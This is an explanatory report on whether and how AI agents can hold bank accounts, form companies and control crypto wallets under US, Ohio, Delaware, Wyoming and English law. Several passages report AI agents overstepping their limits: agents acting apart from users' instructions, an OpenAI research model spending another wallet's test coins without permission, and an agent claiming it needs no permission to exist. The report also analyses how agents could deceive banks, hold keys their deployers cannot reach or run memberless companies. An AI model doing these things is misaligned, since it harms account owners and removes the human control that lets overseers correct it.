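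The duty to identify the customer still applies when a start-up places its own app between the customer and the bank. The US rule lets a bank rely on another financial institution's checks only if that institution has a federal regulator, has its own anti-money-laundering duties, and certifies each year that it is carrying out the checks. A start-up that does not qualify can still collect documents on the bank's behalf, but the bank remains responsible if the checks are poor.

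Other products let an agent spend from a person's existing account. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the brokerage Robinhood has launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card, and that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions. These products are useful to people who want software to shop or invest for them, but they do not help an agent that has no account holder to act for.

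### Banks that refuse other companies' agents

Some customers have given an AI agent their bank username and password, which lets them involve it in their banking without a special product. In October 2026 several large US banks began to resist this practice.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not allow outside AI agents to log into customers' accounts or carry out transactions. Customers can still let certain data-sharing services read their account information. Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who would be liable for a payment that an AI authorised, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase has also announced a block. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four major US banks now refuse access to such agents.

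The banks' main stated concern is safety. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents, but a person familiar with the matter said it had seen no rogue ones. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, receives a daily report on how many agents the firm has blocked, and said the number was small.

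Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest, and an agent could move it to a higher-paying account every night. Albu reports that US lenders have raised this possibility with regulators. Banks worried about losing deposits have an incentive to overstate the danger, though the danger may still be real.

These blocks affect an agent's daily use of an account, which the customer identification rule largely does not regulate. They are company policies rather than legal duties, so a bank can drop them when it finds a way to control agents or make money from them. The blocks also work only if the bank recognises that it is dealing with software.

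### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

In November 2026, banks began to address AI agents in their customer contracts. Citi added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent their login details, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or exceeds the authority the customer gave it. Citi accepts no duty to investigate and reserves the right to block any such agent without notice.

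Under the same section, if login details that a customer gave to an agent leak to other people or agents, Citi will also treat what they do with those details as authorised.

Citi's definition of an AI agent includes software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer. A simple script that pays the rent every month would probably qualify. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides, so a customer may bear more risk when an outside agent makes a transfer than when Citi's own software makes the same transfer.

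Wells Fargo made a similar change. Its notice, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, warns that the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The agreement itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The terms, which also cover business banking, took effect on 24 November, the day PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported the change.

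The evidence on PNC and Citizens is less direct. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The same account reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America announced comparable policies in October, and that the banks are unwilling to reverse transactions that automated assistants began, even mistaken ones. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) also reports that banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

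These terms are the banks' own attribution rules, and they settle by contract a question that US law on electronic contracts leaves uncertain. The company whose agent overspent on office chairs might escape its contract with the seller, but under terms like Citi's the same argument would not help it recover the money from its bank.

### Limits on what the banks can impose

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose when somebody makes an unauthorised transfer from their account, and a bank cannot take this protection away by contract. For example, a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft usually loses no more than $50. The Act covers only consumers, so a business would have to rely on other law.

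It is uncertain whether the limit applies to AI agents, and *Agentic AI Payments*, a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, an American banking trade group, warns that it may not. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or password, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. For example, a man who lends his debit card to a friend usually cannot make the bank pay if the friend withdraws more than they agreed.

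Banks would like to treat an AI agent like a friend who was given the customer's login details. Dunya News reports the view that a transaction cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared those details. But the regulation refers to a person, and an AI agent is not one. A bank could argue that the agent is only a tool, so the customer made the transfer. The customer could reply that nobody authorised a transfer that contradicted their instructions. Both arguments are plausible, and courts have not yet decided between them.

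The customer has a better case if a criminal steals the password from the agent, because the criminal is a person and the customer never gave them the password. Under the regulation's official commentary, carelessness such as writing a PIN on a card also does not increase a consumer's liability. Citi's agreement makes an exception for "applicable law" in the clause on an agent's errors, but not in the clause on leaked passwords. A court could still apply the Act to both clauses.

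### Proposals to "know your agent"

Banks check identities when they open accounts and then use passwords, phone codes and similar tests to decide whether an instruction is genuine. An AI agent with the customer's password may pass those tests without revealing that it is software. American Banker reports that a panel of experts considered two questions unresolved: how a bank can confirm that an agent is authorised to act, and who absorbs the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

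A group of proposals called "know your agent" deals mainly with the first question. Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Group's business technology arm, described the idea at a conference in September 2026. He thought a financial institution should be able to find out what the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, *'Know your agent'*, 2026).

Such a check might work as follows. A traveller asks an agent to book a hotel for up to $800. The agent presents the hotel's payment company with a credential showing which firm operates the agent, which cardholder it is acting for and how much it may spend. The payment company confirms the credential and charges $750. If the agent later tries to buy a $3,000 watch, the system declines the payment because the cardholder authorised only the hotel booking.

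This would require banks, card networks and shops to recognise one another's credentials. On 6 September 2026, Ant International announced that it was working with Mastercard and Visa on a common framework for this. The companies are using BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. The central bank's involvement suggests official interest but does not create a legal duty, and no regulator is known to have made "know your agent" checks compulsory.

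AI agents pose a practical difficulty because they are less predictable than the payment systems they use. An agent may answer the same prompt in different ways, while a payment system has to give the same result every time, according to an April 2026 International Monetary Fund note that Gordon cites. Confirming that an agent belongs to a particular customer does not establish that it will follow the customer's instructions, though a spending limit can cap the damage if it does not.

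The proposals would add to KYC checks rather than replace them. Bian's questions about ownership and authorisation assume that the agent has a principal, so an agent without one could not answer them. If banks widely adopted such checks, payments would become easier for agents with known owners but harder for ownerless agents, especially those that now pass as human customers by using somebody's password.

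### How strongly the duty binds an agent

Regulators can punish banks for failures in identity checks. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges over its anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. That case mainly concerned poor transaction monitoring, but the customer identification programme is part of the same set of duties. Under the EU's new rules, the maximum fine for serious failures by a bank must be at least €10 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher.

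The duty to identify the customer therefore prevents an AI agent from getting a bank account without a willing or deceived legal person, but it has much less effect once the account is open. If a willing person passes the checks and then gives an agent control, the bank has correctly identified its customer, even if that customer never looks at the account again. Some banks now try to block agents, but the identification rule does not require them to.

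Even when an agent controls a bank account, the money legally belongs to the person who opened it. Suppose Maria opens an account, gives an agent the password and lets it trade. The agent makes $20,000 and spends some of it on servers. Maria can withdraw the rest at any time. If she goes bankrupt, her creditors can claim it, and if she dies, it passes to her heirs. The agent cannot object to any of this in court, so its access to the money depends on Maria's cooperation, solvency and survival.

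A company would protect the agent from some of these risks, because Maria's personal creditors could not take the company's money directly. They might still take her shares, which would let them dismiss whoever is operating the account.

The other way around the duty is to deceive the bank, and identity checks are far from perfect. Criminals use stolen identities, forged documents and people who lend their names for a fee. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that fraudsters were using AI-generated images and videos to get past identity checks. The US rule requires banks to verify a customer's identity only "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and lets them finish after opening the account.

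Some small sums are also exempt from the strictest controls. The US regulations on prepaid products do not generally cover a gift card that works at only one retailer and holds no more than $2,000. Such a card is of limited use to an agent that needs to pay many suppliers.

An agent that gets an account through deception has to keep deceiving the bank. The bank monitors transactions, and a sudden change in activity may lead it to ask for more documents or a conversation with the customer. If it doubts the customer's identity, it can freeze or close the account. The agent would then lose access to the balance, because it would have to prove that it was the customer to claim it. If no rightful owner claimed the money, it could eventually pass to the state as unclaimed property.

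## Aineko LLC: a company reportedly formed by an AI agent

An AI agent that spends from somebody's personal bank account can lose the money if that person dies or goes bankrupt. A company reduces this risk because it owns money in its own name and can outlast its founder. In the United States, small businesses often use the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts. In May 2026 a start-up said its AI agent had formed an LLC by itself.

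### ClawBank's announcement

ClawBank sells legal and financial services for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction, and cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. The names come from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which Manfred Macx is an inventor who gives his ideas away and Aineko is his robot cat.

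According to TodayOnChain's summary of a report by the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*, the agent had obtained an insured US bank account, a crypto wallet and an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to businesses. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said that the agent, Manfred, could already exchange more than 30 cryptocurrencies and move the proceeds to its bank account (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*). The trading feature he had built the agent for was not yet ready.

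Conder calls Aineko a "zero-human company". BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells crypto infrastructure, says that no human typed the answers into the IRS website and that the EIN came back in seconds. A post on Manfred's social media account read "I do not need permission to exist", according to da Costa's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

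An AI agent may well have filled in every form, since current agents can easily do this. The legal question is whose names it entered, because several of the forms require a person's name.

### Who can form an Ohio company

The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute articles of organization and deliver them to Ohio's secretary of state. The articles must give the company's name and the name and street address of its statutory agent, who receives lawsuits and other official papers for the company. The agent must sign a written acceptance. The company comes into existence when the secretary of state files the articles, or on a later date specified in the articles.

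The articles do not have to name the members. Aineko's public record could therefore be complete and accurate without revealing who owns the company.

Software cannot be the "person" who executes the articles. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.01 Limited liability company definitions* (2021) defines a person as an individual, an entity, a trust, an estate, a government or one of several kinds of representative, and "entity" covers only organisations such as companies and partnerships. The same definitions allow electronic signatures. If Conder let Manfred put Conder's name on the articles, Ohio's electronic transactions statute would probably treat the signature as Conder's, which would make him the organiser even if he never saw the document.

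The outcome is less clear if an agent signs only as itself. Under the statute, filing creates the company, and the secretary of state is not required to investigate who signed. A creditor seeking to hold the people behind the company liable might later argue that nobody had validly formed it. A court would have to decide whether the filing cured the defect.

Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a personal blog post, claims that Manfred used a gap in American law that has existed since 1819, the year the Supreme Court decided *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, a case about the rights of a chartered college. The post argues that nobody has since written a rule against non-humans creating corporations. Ohio does allow some non-humans to form companies, since one company can be the organiser of another. But the state's definition of a person excludes software, so the supposed gap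 does not exist there.

### The person behind the tax number

The IRS requires a human name more explicitly than Ohio does. Every applicant for an EIN must name a "responsible party", and the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require this to be an individual, "that is, a natural person", unless the applicant is a government body. The law firm Morgan Lewis dates the restriction to December 2017. Before then, a company could name another company as its responsible party.

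The responsible party must own or control the business, or have "ultimate effective control" over it. In practice, this person must be able to direct its money and other assets. They must also supply a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. A foreigner who cannot get either may write "foreign" on a paper form, but the online application works only if the owner or principal officer has a valid taxpayer number. If Manfred really got its EIN online within seconds, the application probably included someone's taxpayer number.

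ClawBank's account is hard to reconcile with these rules. Conder would be the obvious person to name on the application, which applicants sign under penalty of perjury. If he was named and can direct Aineko's money, the application was correct, but Aineko is not a zero-human company in any legal sense. If he was named but has given up control to Manfred, he does not meet the IRS definition, and the application was wrong.

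A person who only lends their name does not qualify either. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* describes a nominee as someone with limited authority to act for a business while it is being set up and little or no control over its assets. Nominees may not apply for an EIN. A business that has listed a nominee must correct the record, and any business must report a change of responsible party within 60 days.

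These rules depend heavily on honesty. The IRS can check a taxpayer number, but it does not monitor how a small company makes its decisions. A person could truthfully claim the power to direct the company's money and then never use it. The IRS does limit each responsible party to one EIN per day, so an agent that wanted 100 companies would need either 100 days or more than one person.

### Conder as guarantor

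The Rentier Digital post reports that Conder "signed as legal guarantor for the LLC" and would be responsible if the company broke a contract or injured somebody. A guarantor promises to pay someone else's debt if that person does not.

The post is weak evidence of a guarantee. It cites no document and contradicts itself about Conder's part, describing Manfred as acting alone but also remarking that "Conder filled a form". Ohio law does not require an LLC to have a guarantor. Banks and landlords sometimes ask a small company's owner for a personal guarantee, but this normally covers a particular debt. The post may be describing Conder's role as the responsible party or as the individual the bank identified.

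Griffin makes the more modest point that US law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered bodies, and that a human developer is behind ClawBank. This follows from the rules whether or not Conder guaranteed anything.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Aineko LLC exists | ClawBank cites an Ohio registration, which the public can look up |
| The company has a tax number | ClawBank's statement |
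| It has an insured bank account and a crypto wallet | ClawBank's statement and posts on Manfred's account |
| Manfred decided to form the company without direct instruction | ClawBank's statement |
| No human took part | Statements by Conder and ClawBank, in tension with the IRS rule on responsible parties |
| Conder guaranteed the company's obligations | Rentier Digital's post |

JBizNews notes that a manifesto in Manfred's name claimed a bank account before Aineko was registered. If the claim was accurate, that account must have belonged to Conder, ClawBank or some other legal person, because Aineko did not yet exist and US banks must identify a person behind every account.

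ClawBank also had a commercial reason to play down human involvement. In its announcement, the company said that other agents using its service could now launch US companies.

In a later demonstration, two incorporated ClawBank agents negotiated a contract for a logo and signed it electronically. According to Unchained, Conder had told them to find another company and trade something with it. The agents apparently had the autonomy to choose what to trade and on what terms, but not whether to trade. ClawBank may be describing similarly limited autonomy when it says that Manfred had no "direct instruction" to form a company. The parties to the logo contract would be the two companies, so the contract could be valid without any change in the legal status of AI.

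### Similar services that name a human

Other companies that offer to incorporate an AI agent are more open about the person involved. Meow, the financial technology company that offers agent banking, lets an agent apply for an account by email and fill in the business details. The agent then sends a link to the human beneficial owner, who completes the identity check, according to Meow's *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*. According to Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, the person setting up the company provides its type, state, name and beneficial owner, and has the company, account and payment card about 15 minutes later. Meow recommends a separate LLC for each agent partly to limit how much a business can lose when one agent goes wrong.

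Clawprint, a service listed on the software directory ClawHub, explicitly has the agent run the business while a human "sponsor" legally owns it, passes the identity checks and delegates authority to the agent through the company's internal agreement. The sponsor must be a US citizen or resident with a Social Security number. Forming a Wyoming company this way costs about $150 and takes three to ten days. ClawHub flags the software as suspicious, so it is not reliable evidence of how well this arrangement works, but the division of roles fits the legal requirements better than ClawBank's description does.

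### A company with no members

In these arrangements, a human can still take the company back from the agent. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for more than a decade that US law allows the last human to leave the company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) observed that Bitcoin had let software do business without a bank or dependence on a particular person's finances. He suggested an LLC with no members as a legal form for such software.

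The method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, which is the company's internal rulebook, under which the company must do what a particular program decides.
3. The member transfers the program to the company, with any money or equipment it needs.
4. The member resigns, and the operating agreement provides for the company to continue without members.

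The program would be the company's property, not a legal person, but nobody would have the right to overrule it. The company could own a house or file a lawsuit, and the program would decide when to do so. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) calls this legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it". *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) points out that the method does not require clever software. A script that bought $10 of bitcoin every Monday could run such a company.

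The fourth step causes the most trouble because state laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern responds that many rules in LLC statutes are defaults, which an operating agreement can replace. He reads the 90-day rule in the model statute that many states follow as one of these. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* notes that the claim is limited to some states, then considers the idea under Swiss law.

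Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, disputed this reading in a 2018 article on the legal status of autonomous systems. He argued that LLC statutes, read as a whole, do not let a company continue indefinitely without members. Ohio's statute is a useful test of his argument because it would govern any attempt to remove the last human from Aineko.

Some of the Ohio text supports Bayern's argument. Under Chapter 1706 of the Ohio Revised Code, courts must give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract and to operating agreements. Its list of things an operating agreement may not do includes removing the duty of good faith, but not keeping a company alive without members. The chapter also gives an LLC perpetual duration and binds the company to its own operating agreement.

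Other provisions favour Scherer. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.47 Dissolution* dissolves a company 90 days after its last member leaves. For certain kinds of departure, it makes an exception if a substitute member joins, or if the operating agreement provides for one to join within the 90 days. The legislature thus considered how an agreement might save a company that had lost its last member, and it allowed for a replacement. The section does not add "unless the operating agreement provides otherwise". By definition, an operating agreement is an agreement of the members or a declaration by the sole member, and it governs relations among the members and between them and the company. It is doubtful that this includes a power to remove the need for members. A memberless Aineko would therefore probably dissolve after 90 days.

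Dissolution would not necessarily stop the program. A dissolved company is supposed to pay its debts and close down, but a memberless company has no owner to make sure it does. Ohio does not require LLCs to file annual reports, so the state might not notice. The company's bank could keep processing payments until it asked about the manager and got no satisfactory reply. The agent would be at risk when somebody, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice, had a reason to look.

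An LLC could also have a member without having a human owner. Ohio law lets any person be a member, and its definition of a person includes companies. Someone could form two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then resign from both. Each company would still have a member, so the 90-day rule would not apply, but no human would own either of them. A judge might see this as an obvious evasion, but the statute's text does not clearly rule it out.

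Law professor Lynn LoPucki took the argument further in his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, arguing that algorithms could lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. If one government banned such companies, they could re-register under another, and states that earn registration fees would have little incentive to refuse them. LoPucki also thought that governments, especially in the United States, could not tell which companies had a human in control. He expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime, because there would be no human to arrest.

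No court is known to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, responds to critics who predict that judges would find a way to prevent one, either because the result is too strange or because judges fear robots. He rejects this as an objection to his reading of the statutes, but the prediction may still be right. A judge with two plausible readings of a dissolution clause can choose the one that keeps a human in the company, and Scherer's article provides arguments for doing so.

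### Ooki DAO and Wyoming's law

Courts have dealt with organisations that claimed to be run by code, known as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO's rules are partly written into programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. People who hold its digital tokens usually vote on changes.

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO for illegally offering leveraged crypto trading. A company called bZeroX had built the platform and handed control of it to the DAO in 2021. According to the CFTC, bZeroX's founders believed this would put the platform beyond the reach of regulators. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the CFTC delivered its lawsuit through the help chat box on the website and a post in the online forum. A federal court in California accepted this.

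Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment against it. He held that it was a "person" under the federal commodities statute and an unincorporated association that could be sued. He fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

The judge found that the token holders who voted on the platform's affairs were an unincorporated association, which is a group of people who have joined together for a common purpose. The judgment did not make software a person, and an AI agent working alone has no such group. If the only token holders were AI agents, a court would have to look for the people who owned those tokens.

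Token holders may also be personally liable. In March 2023 another federal court in California let victims of a $55 million theft from the same platform go ahead with a negligence claim against it. The court accepted that the token holders might be partners in an ordinary partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. Registering as a company avoids that risk.

Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets DAOs register as a special kind of LLC. The law originally allowed a company to declare itself "algorithmically managed", with its blockchain programs in charge. This sounds like the form Bayern had in mind, but a person must sign the articles, and the company must have at least one member and a registered agent in Wyoming. The programs must be updatable, and a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year dissolves. In 2024, Wyoming added a separate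 form for nonprofit groups with at least 100 members. A person can use either law to let code make many of an organisation's decisions, but neither provides for an organisation with no people in it.

### Identity checks at the company register

An Ohio filing requires a person's name, but the formation statute does not require proof that the person exists. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, every company must have at least one human director, and since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity, typically by matching their face to a passport or similar document online. Existing directors had to do so over the following year. The same duty applies to "people with significant control", who include anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. An authorised accountant, lawyer or company formation firm can carry out the check instead.

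An AI agent could still prepare all the papers for a British company, but it would need a human to pass the identity check. A made-up director would no longer be enough, so the agent would have to recruit a real one or use a stolen identity. As with a bank's checks, a director who approves whatever the software suggests can pass as easily as one who runs the business, although that director still has a duty to the company to exercise independent judgement.

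The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 brought the United States close to a similar system. It required more than 30 million companies to give FinCEN each beneficial owner's name, date of birth and home address, with an image of an identity document. Companies formed from 2024 also had to identify their "company applicants", the individual who filed the formation papers and the one mainly responsible for directing the filing.

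FinCEN exempted American companies from its reporting rules in March 2025, more than a year before ClawBank's announcement. Under the earlier rules, Aineko would have had 30 days to give the government the name of a human who filed or directed its paperwork. That report would have been confidential, but investigators could have used it to check the claim that no human took part. Now the requirements to name a human come mainly from the IRS and the company's bank.

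### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, the legal home of a large share of big American companies, is considering a legal form designed for AI. Fortune (2026) published a proposal by the state's secretary of state and John Nay for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. They argue that a ban would not work, and that giving an autonomous system a legal identity would create a defined target for lawsuits and make the system's conduct easier to trace. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the state was still considering the law on 19 November 2026. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) says the law would allow AI agents to manage companies but would still require a single human.

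The plan has met resistance in Congress. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about it. Ohio's legislature has considered a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, while Argentina's government wants AI to be able to run companies without human employees.

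The argument that an AIC would give victims a target for lawsuits is only partly convincing. A victim can already sue an ordinary LLC, but needs the company to have enough money to pay. An AIC with $500 would be easy to identify but hardly worth suing. The value of the new form would depend on whether Delaware required insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and on what the single human had to do.

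### What a company gives an agent

A company solves most of the problems an AI agent has with contracts and property. Aineko can own a server, or lease one for a year and sue if the supplier does not deliver. The agent has none of these rights itself, but it can use them as long as it directs the company.

The law also does not require the human owner to supervise closely. Ohio lets a written operating agreement remove most of the duties that members and managers owe the company, but not the duty of good faith. An agent cannot formally be a manager, because a manager must be a person who has agreed to serve. But the company can adopt the agent's decisions as its own, just as a trading firm is bound by its trading program.

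Several human roles remain. The organiser's job ends when the state files the articles. The company must keep a statutory agent, but this can be a commercial firm that provides an address for many companies and takes no interest in what they do. Clawprint puts the cost at about $10 a month. The IRS and the bank both ask for the name of someone with real control of the company, and the bank may ask further questions later.

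The member is the hardest to do without and the most dangerous to the agent. Under Ohio's default rules, a sole member can dissolve the company at any time and keep whatever is left after it pays its debts. The member could try to give up this power in the operating agreement. Ohio lets an agreement bar amendments until certain conditions are met, and one condition could in theory be the software's approval. But the people a condition is meant to benefit can waive it, and software is not a person under the statute. A court might well conclude that the condition benefited only the member, who could then waive it and shut the agent out.

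## Crypto wallets: holding money without opening an account

Opening a bank account or forming a company requires a person's name, and that person can often take the money back from an AI agent. A program can create a crypto wallet in a fraction of a second without a name or anyone's permission, so an AI agent can hold money in practice even though no legal system is known to let it own any.

### Keys instead of names

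A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin or ether consists of entries on a blockchain. The entries assign coins to addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers. A self-custody wallet, meaning one with no institution in charge of it, works like this:

1. The wallet software picks a huge random number, called the private key.
2. It calculates a public key from the private key, and an address from the public key. Nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation.
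3. Other people send coins to the address.
4. To spend the coins, the software uses the private key to sign a payment instruction.
5. The computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature against the public key. If the signature is valid and the address has enough coins, they record the payment.

Anyone who generates a pair of keys can start transacting without a passport or a sponsor. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) calls this property fundamental for autonomous agents.

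The coins stay on the blockchain, and the wallet only stores the keys. According to *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a thief who obtains a private key has full access to everything that key controls, and a user who loses the key also loses the coins, because no one can recreate the key.

Many people avoid this risk by leaving their coins with an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrencies for its customers. The exchange keeps the keys, and the customer has an account with a password, much as at a bank. Seymour and Goodell (2024), in *Custodial and Non-Custodial Wallets*, explain that whether a wallet is custodial depends on who controls the assets, not on whether it is a device or a program.

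The owner of an AI agent usually keeps a copy of the agent's private key or can get one from the server. However, some processors have a sealed area where an agent can generate a key that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes this technique and cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, as a working example of AI agents with their own wallets.

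### Control without title

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models, an internal version of GPT-5.6 Sol, had spent someone else's coins. The model needed coins to pay the fee for putting a program on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) reports that the model used publicly exposed recovery phrases, which are lists of words from which wallet software can rebuild a private key. The model did not have the wallet owner's permission, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol AI Model Spent Unauthorized ETH to Deploy Smart Contract* (Ishtiaque, 2026).

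Sepolia coins are meant to be worthless, so the loss was trivial, but the same thing could happen with real money. A blockchain accepts any valid signature and cannot check whether the signer had a right to the coins.

Courts look at more than who holds the private key when they decide who owns crypto coins. *The Property Law of Crypto Tokens* (2023) compares a stolen private key to stolen house keys, which let a burglar in but do not make the burglar the owner. It discusses the liquidation of Torque, a crypto trading platform, in which a court in the British Virgin Islands had to decide which coins belonged to the company. The court accepted that whoever holds the private key generally owns the coins, but said the circumstances of each case could change this. For example, Torque had generated the keys for some customers' personal wallets but had no access to them afterwards, so the coins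 in those wallets were not the company's.

### Two statutes on digital property

The Uniform Commercial Code is a set of model commercial laws that US states enact with some variations. Its new Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", which include most cryptocurrencies. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 12-102*.

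Slides on the website of the Maine Legislature explain that control under Article 12 is the digital equivalent of possessing a physical object. New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* sets out the test. A person has control of a coin if they have:

- the power to enjoy substantially all of its benefit
- the exclusive power to stop others from doing so, and to transfer control to someone else
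- a way to identify themselves as the holder of these powers.

A cryptographic key is enough to meet the third condition, so the holder can remain anonymous. An AI agent with the only copy of a private key would therefore fail the test only because it is not a person under the Code.

If the agent's owner can copy the key, the owner has control and the agent's access makes no legal difference. If the key is sealed inside a processor, possibly nobody has control. Article 12 lets one person have control through another person who acknowledges holding the coins for them, but software cannot be that second person. A court might still find that an owner has control if the agent reliably sends coins wherever the owner tells it to.

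Article 12 also separates control of a coin from title to it. Other law decides who owns the coin, except that someone who gives value for it, obtains control of it in good faith and has no notice of anyone else's claim takes it free of that claim. Suppose an AI agent steals five ether and pays them to a web designer who suspects nothing. The designer can keep them, and the victim has to try to recover the loss from someone else. The answer is less certain if the agent has no principal, because the Code defines a purchase as a voluntary transaction, and a court might doubt that software alone can enter into one.

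English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by suing. A bitcoin is neither. Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), a thing can be property even if it fits neither category. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025), the Act came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and closely follows the Commission's recommendations.

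Clyde & Co's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) explains that owners of digital assets can now enforce their rights if the assets are stolen or misused. But the Act's only substantive section concerns what can be owned and does not mention who can own it, so an AI agent still cannot own property under English law, including bitcoin.

### Who owns coins that only an agent can move

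The answer probably depends on how the agent got the coins.

| How the coins reached the wallet | Likely owner |
|---|---|
| A principal supplied them for the agent to spend | The principal |
| The agent earned them while working for a principal | The principal, who is the party to the contract with the customer |
| The agent took them without permission | The victim |
| A donor sent them as a gift to the AI | Uncertain: perhaps the person who runs the AI, perhaps still the donor |
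| The agent's owner has died | The owner's heirs, after creditors |
| The agent earned them with no principal | Uncertain: perhaps whoever launched it, perhaps the customers who paid, perhaps nobody |

An owner who cannot access the private key still has title to the coins. Unlike an AI agent, the owner can sue a thief who takes the coins and claim them if they turn up at an exchange.

If the coins have no owner, the agent's position is even worse. In English and American law, the first person to take control of an ownerless thing can often become its owner. A hacker who extracted the agent's private key might argue that they now owned the coins and had not committed theft, which in English law requires property "belonging to another".

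### When a court orders a seizure

Courts can make orders about coins without knowing who holds them. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer had paid hackers a ransom of $950,000 in bitcoin to unlock a client's computers. Investigators traced 96 of the coins to an address at the exchange Bitfinex. The English High Court treated bitcoin as property and ordered the unknown holders not to move the coins. It also ordered the exchange to reveal what it knew about them. The insurer needed an exchange as well as a court order because unknown hackers could have ignored the order.

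The US government can also bring a case against property itself. In 2020 it sued about 69,370 bitcoin, then worth around $1 billion, that a hacker had taken from the online drug market Silk Road. The hacker agreed to give up the coins and transferred them to the government. Without the hacker's cooperation or another way to get the private key, the government could have won title to the coins but been unable to move them.

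If an AI agent had the only key, a court could not threaten anyone with prison for refusing to hand it over. The court could stop the agent from spending by ordering the hosting company to shut down the server, but if the key existed nowhere else, the shutdown might also destroy access to the coins. To recover the money, a victim would have to persuade the court to preserve the machine, and might still be unable to extract the key.

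### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that became known as the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, built it from an open AI model and connected it to an account on X in June 2024. It posted mostly crude jokes and promoted a mock religion based on an old internet meme.

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen found the account, negotiated with the chatbot and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. The online essay *Truth Terminal* reports that the money went to Ayrey's own wallet. On 10 October an anonymous user created a coin called GOAT, named after the meme, and the chatbot endorsed it after Ayrey asked for its opinion. Speculators then sent GOAT and other coins to a wallet they regarded as the chatbot's.

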